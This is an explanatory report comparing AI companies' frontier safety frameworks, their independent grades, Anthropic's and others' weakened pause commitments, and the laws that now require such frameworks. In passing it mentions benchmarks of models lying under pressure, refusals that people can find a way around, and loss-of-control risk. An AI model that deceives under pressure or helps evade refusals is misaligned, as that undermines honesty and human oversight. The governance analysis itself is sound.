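| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | – |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Naver, Magic, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
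| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability, such as oversight by a board or outsiders | 12 | – |
| A policy for updating the framework | 12 | – |

Six companies have all nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon has eight, Magic seven, xAI six, Naver and NVIDIA five each, and Cohere four.

The least common element is drawing out a model's full capabilities, but the thresholds depend on it. Testers who use poor instructions or withhold useful tools can make a model look weaker than it is. The second model from Larch, the fictional company, raised novices' success rate by 17 points. With better instructions, Larch might have measured 25 points, which would have put the model over its threshold of 20.

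These counts have two limitations. METR took the nine elements from the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and looked for them in the nine later frameworks, so a company with a different but sensible approach would score badly. The counts also depend on how generously METR reads a passage. Between March and December 2025, METR began to credit Cohere with safeguards on deployed models and NVIDIA with conditions for halting development, although its inventory shows no revision of either company's framework.

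Every company has a policy for updating its framework, but the number of revisions varies a lot. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4. The December 2025 inventory shows no revisions for Naver, Magic, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon or NVIDIA.

### How they differ

The companies' frameworks cover different risks. All except Cohere's cover chemical or biological weapons in some form, and most cover cyberattacks. Only those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon address AI that automates AI research. Naver and xAI include loss of control, and Google DeepMind includes misalignment. Meta and G42 at first covered only weapons and cyberattacks, but Meta added loss of control in April 2026.

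Even companies that worry about the same danger measure it differently. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares what a novice could do with its model to what they could do with the tools available in 2021. In early 2025 Anthropic used the online resources of 2023 as its baseline, and Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. All three baselines are at least fixed, so they avoid the problem of comparing each model only with the one before, which could let small increases in risk add up.

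Most companies that set thresholds describe a capability in words. G42's threshold for biological threats includes enabling someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a weapon. G42 also plans measures for biological design tools, which are specialised AI systems rather than general chatbots. Microsoft rates each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical risk. It prefers verbal descriptions to numbers because they are more flexible while the science is still developing. Amazon sets "Critical Capability Thresholds" for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and its developers must apply safeguards when a model crosses one. Magic published only illustrative thresholds but promised to develop detailed tests before deploying frontier coding models.

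Meta's framework starts with catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known biological and chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill, and describes scenarios that could lead to each one. In one scenario, a small group becomes able to carry out complex laboratory procedures reliably. In the original framework, a model reaches the critical threshold if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a scenario, and Meta promises to stop development if it cannot reduce the risk. Meta was the only company in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) with outcome-based thresholds.

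The word "uniquely" is a problem for this approach. Larch's third model raised novices' success rate by 31 points. If a competitor's model gave them the same help, Larch could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable anything, and both companies could release their models.

xAI relies more on numbers. In its February 2025 draft, it described thresholds and benchmarks that "could be used", without committing itself to them. In the final version of 20 August, its criteria for deployment include answering fewer than 1 in 20 questions on restricted subjects such as biological weapons. It also requires a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure.

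Outsiders can check figures like these more easily than Microsoft's verbal scale. But the limit on answers measures how often a model refuses, so a model can pass while still having dangerous knowledge, which someone could get by finding a way around the refusals. A model could also lie in almost half of the MASK cases and still pass.

The companies also set different thresholds for severe harm. xAI's framework covers events that could cause more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's definition starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 500 people would therefore meet xAI's definition but probably not OpenAI's.

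Naver aims to evaluate its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if their performance has increased sixfold. Regular testing can catch gradual changes that a company might miss if it tested only before a launch. However, METR found no capability thresholds in Naver's framework, so it is less clear which test results should cause alarm.

Cohere and NVIDIA differ most from the common pattern. Cohere sells AI to businesses and concentrates on risks to those customers: malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure computer code. NVIDIA mentions weapons and cyberattacks, as well as manipulation and large-scale discrimination, but it assesses risk product by product, according to a model's capabilities, intended use and autonomy. These concerns are reasonable for companies that sell to other businesses, but most of Cohere's risks are much less severe than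 the catastrophes that the other frameworks address, and neither company has set a capability threshold.

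## Do the frameworks meet the promise, and has the commitment to stop held?

Three outside groups have graded the companies' frameworks, and all three gave low marks. One of them, a watchdog group called the Midas Project, measured the companies against the Commitments themselves. It published its tracker in February 2025, as the deadline passed and before OpenAI and xAI revised their frameworks. The best grade was a B-, six companies got an F, and ten of the sixteen original signatories fell short on at least one component.

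SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, set a harder test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who is responsible for doing so, with each of these four areas weighted equally. In the March 2026 revision, the median score was 18%.

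The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is broader, with safety frameworks as one of six areas. Not all of its seven reviewers graded every area. The reviewers chose their own weightings, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Signatory | SaferAI's overall score | Institute's grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | Not covered |
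| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not covered |
| Amazon | 18% | Not covered |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| NVIDIA | 16% | Not covered |
| Magic | 11% | Not covered |
| Naver | 10% | Not covered |
| Cohere | 8% | Not covered |
| Z.ai | No framework | D- |
| Mistral AI | No framework | F |

The last two columns are not independent. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, although its own reviewers did the grading. SaferAI also helped G42 write the framework that came third. The reviewers gave Z.ai, which received a D-, some credit for having a safety team, so the institute's grades don't measure frameworks alone.

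### Vague thresholds and wide discretion

The assessors' main complaint is that most thresholds are too vague to test. Eight of the twelve frameworks scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds, because companies use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much is meaningful. No company gives a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. OpenAI is more specific about one capability, AI self-improvement, where its threshold is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

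Larch's 20-point threshold would be unusually precise by comparison. Vagueness is a failing under the Seoul text too, which calls for testable thresholds.

Companies also leave themselves a lot of room to decide what happens next. xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are serious enough. OpenAI's executives can make decisions without its internal safety advisory group. Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 50% for its policy on halting development.

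Few people outside the executive team have the power to object. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on having a senior executive dedicated to risk, and all twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

In fairness to the companies, risk management for AI is young, and Stelling and colleagues accept that their benchmark is aspirational. But they also calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median. In governance it would score 75%, against a median of 20%. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, so the newness of AI is a weak excuse for not having them. It is a better excuse for poor risk analysis,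 where a company copying the best existing practice would still score only 28%.

A company may also do more or less than it sets out in its framework. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. SaferAI gives a company credit for having a threshold even if the threshold is dangerously high. So Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't mean it does a third of what it should.

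Mistral objects that the institute's index penalises open models. The objection is partly fair, because an indicator in another part of the index covers stopping users from removing safeguards by further training, which is very hard once anyone can download the weights. But the objection doesn't explain the F for safety frameworks, because a company with open models can publish a framework as easily as anyone else.

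### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic ranked first in both of the later comparisons, so its retreat matters more than most. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures that keep the risks acceptable. But it already included an exception under which Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a competitor developed a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards.

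Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The strictest measures are only recommendations, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), dated 8 July, still says that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

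Anthropic's recommendation for all developers differs greatly from its own plan when it comes to AI that can automate AI research. It recommends that any developer of such a system be required to make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security projects, keep and analyse comprehensive records of its AI development, test its models' behaviour and publish the findings.

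Anthropic replaced the old requirements with two new kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, explain how dangerous Anthropic's models are and whether the models' benefits justify the risk. Anthropic must have a report reviewed externally if it covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information.

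Anthropic also made some promises that depend on its competitors:

- If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and is clearly ahead, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it can.
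- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these covers a close race against a company with weak safeguards. In that case, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

Suppose Larch has tried every mitigation and its third model still raises novices' success rate by 31 points. Paragraph IV would require it to stop, but a policy like Anthropic's would let it continue if a careless rival was about to release a similar model. Larch would then have to publish its reasoning and, if the comparison with rivals played a major role, get approval from its board and a separate oversight trust.

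One of several reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for the change was that its tests had become ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

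Another reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as models reached dangerous levels, but they had turned towards competitiveness and growth instead. It also doubted that any company could meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND describes its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible", and thinks meeting it will probably require help from national security agencies. To its credit, Anthropic refused to define its future safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, because that would have been contrary to the spirit of the policy.

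The broader argument is that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful ones determine how fast AI develops, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy.

None of the four revisions up to July restored the promise. Version 3.1 did make it clearer that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks it should, and version 3.2 let the oversight trust request external reviews.

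Anthropic has kept to at least some of the new policy. It published a first report with version 3.0, and its *Risk Report* (2026) followed in August. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company was also almost three months early in meeting a goal for finding weaknesses in its own safeguards.

In a November 2026 securities filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026), Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The promises to delay depend on having a highly capable model, or being about to have one, so it is unclear whether the filing triggered any of them.

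Anthropic then paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This is evidence that the company will hold models back even when doing so puts it at some disadvantage. But the commitment to stop covers development as well as deployment, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause in development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants the industry to slow down instead, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

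### Changes at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

**OpenAI** revised its framework in April 2025 and can now adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It still promises to halt development if a model reaches the framework's highest capability level, "Critical", before adequate safeguards exist.

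**Google DeepMind** went further in version 3.0 of its framework. Stelling and colleagues found that the company can now justify a release partly on the grounds that the model adds little risk beyond that from competitors' models, which version 2.0 did not allow. Some thresholds also became less exact. The threshold for automating AI research previously gave the example of doubling the 2020–2024 pace of progress, but now refers only to substantial acceleration over "historical rates". One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that the company had effectively voided its earlier commitments to pause.

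**Meta**'s promise to stop depended on competitors from the start, because its original threshold included the word "uniquely". The same institute's reviewers nevertheless thought Meta had since weakened its position on pausing.

Leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind said in 2026 that they would support a pause or at least the option of one. According to the Future of Life Institute, their support in every case depended on several well-resourced companies, including some in China, stopping at the same time and on verifiable terms.

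### Have the companies broken their promise?

There is a straightforward case that a company gives up its commitment to stop when it reserves the right to go ahead anyway, even if it never uses that right. The commitment has no exception for useful models or careless rivals, and the signatories have not amended it.

Anthropic's argument about collective action also fits badly with the purpose of the Commitments. If stopping alone is futile, the obvious remedy is for competitors to promise together, as sixteen companies did in Seoul. That promise is worth little if each signatory can continue because another might. Stelling and colleagues warn that if companies base their standards on competitors' behaviour, those standards could all decline together. Anthropic could reply that the joint promise was never enforceable and that some strong competitors, such as DeepSeek, did not sign it.

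The companies' best defence is the clause that lets their approaches evolve if they publish the changes and their reasons. Anthropic published both at length. Google DeepMind and Meta could also argue that they have only changed or chosen a threshold, which the Commitments leave to them. Anthropic wrote that the situation it was preparing for, in which it would pause while less careful companies continued, had not yet arisen, so it changed the rule before it had to apply it.

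Anthropic has probably not breached the wording of the commitments, because it used an exit the text provides. But its commitment to stop has not held in substance, because a promise about its own models has become mostly a promise about what it will do if its competitors are far behind or equally careful.

The case may be stronger against companies that changed less and explained less. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind and xAI had weakened parts of their frameworks without clear justification, although the clause on evolving approaches requires one. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. xAI could argue that its earlier version was only a draft, but Google DeepMind's earlier version was not.

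### The laws that now require frameworks

Three laws have made parts of the Seoul promise compulsory for some signatories.

| Law | Which signatories it reaches | Maximum fine | Main additions to Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those offering the most capable general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Oversight by the EU's AI Office and reports of serious incidents |
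| California's SB 53 | Those with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | $1 million per violation | A duty to follow the published framework, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same companies as in California | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Incident reports within 72 hours and a new state oversight office |

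The **EU AI Act** has the largest penalties, which the European Commission has been able to impose on these developers since August 2026. Companies can follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it in full, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

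The Code is more demanding than the Commitments in several ways. Developers of the most capable models must cover four named risks, including loss of control, send their framework to the AI Office and, in most cases, bring in independent evaluators. But they don't have to publish the framework in full, so Mistral could comply with the Code and still not keep its Seoul promise.

**SB 53** has been in force since January 2026. It clearly applies to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA meet its revenue threshold, so whether it applies to them depends on how much computation they have used to train a model. Magic and Inflection AI are probably too small to be covered. The law covers risks from a company's internal use of its models, which the Commitments don't mention. Companies must usually report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

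California can fine a company for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. This could encourage companies to promise less, since a vague commitment is harder to break. Companies can also keep their legal duties separate from their more ambitious promises, as Anthropic does with its Frontier Compliance Framework.

The **RAISE Act** takes effect in January 2027 and is close to California's law in most respects.

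Of the three, only the EU's rules come close to the commitment to stop. Companies that follow the Code may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, although they write the criteria themselves. In California, a company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, much as the Seoul text allows. New York's legislature voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban was dropped in negotiations with the governor.
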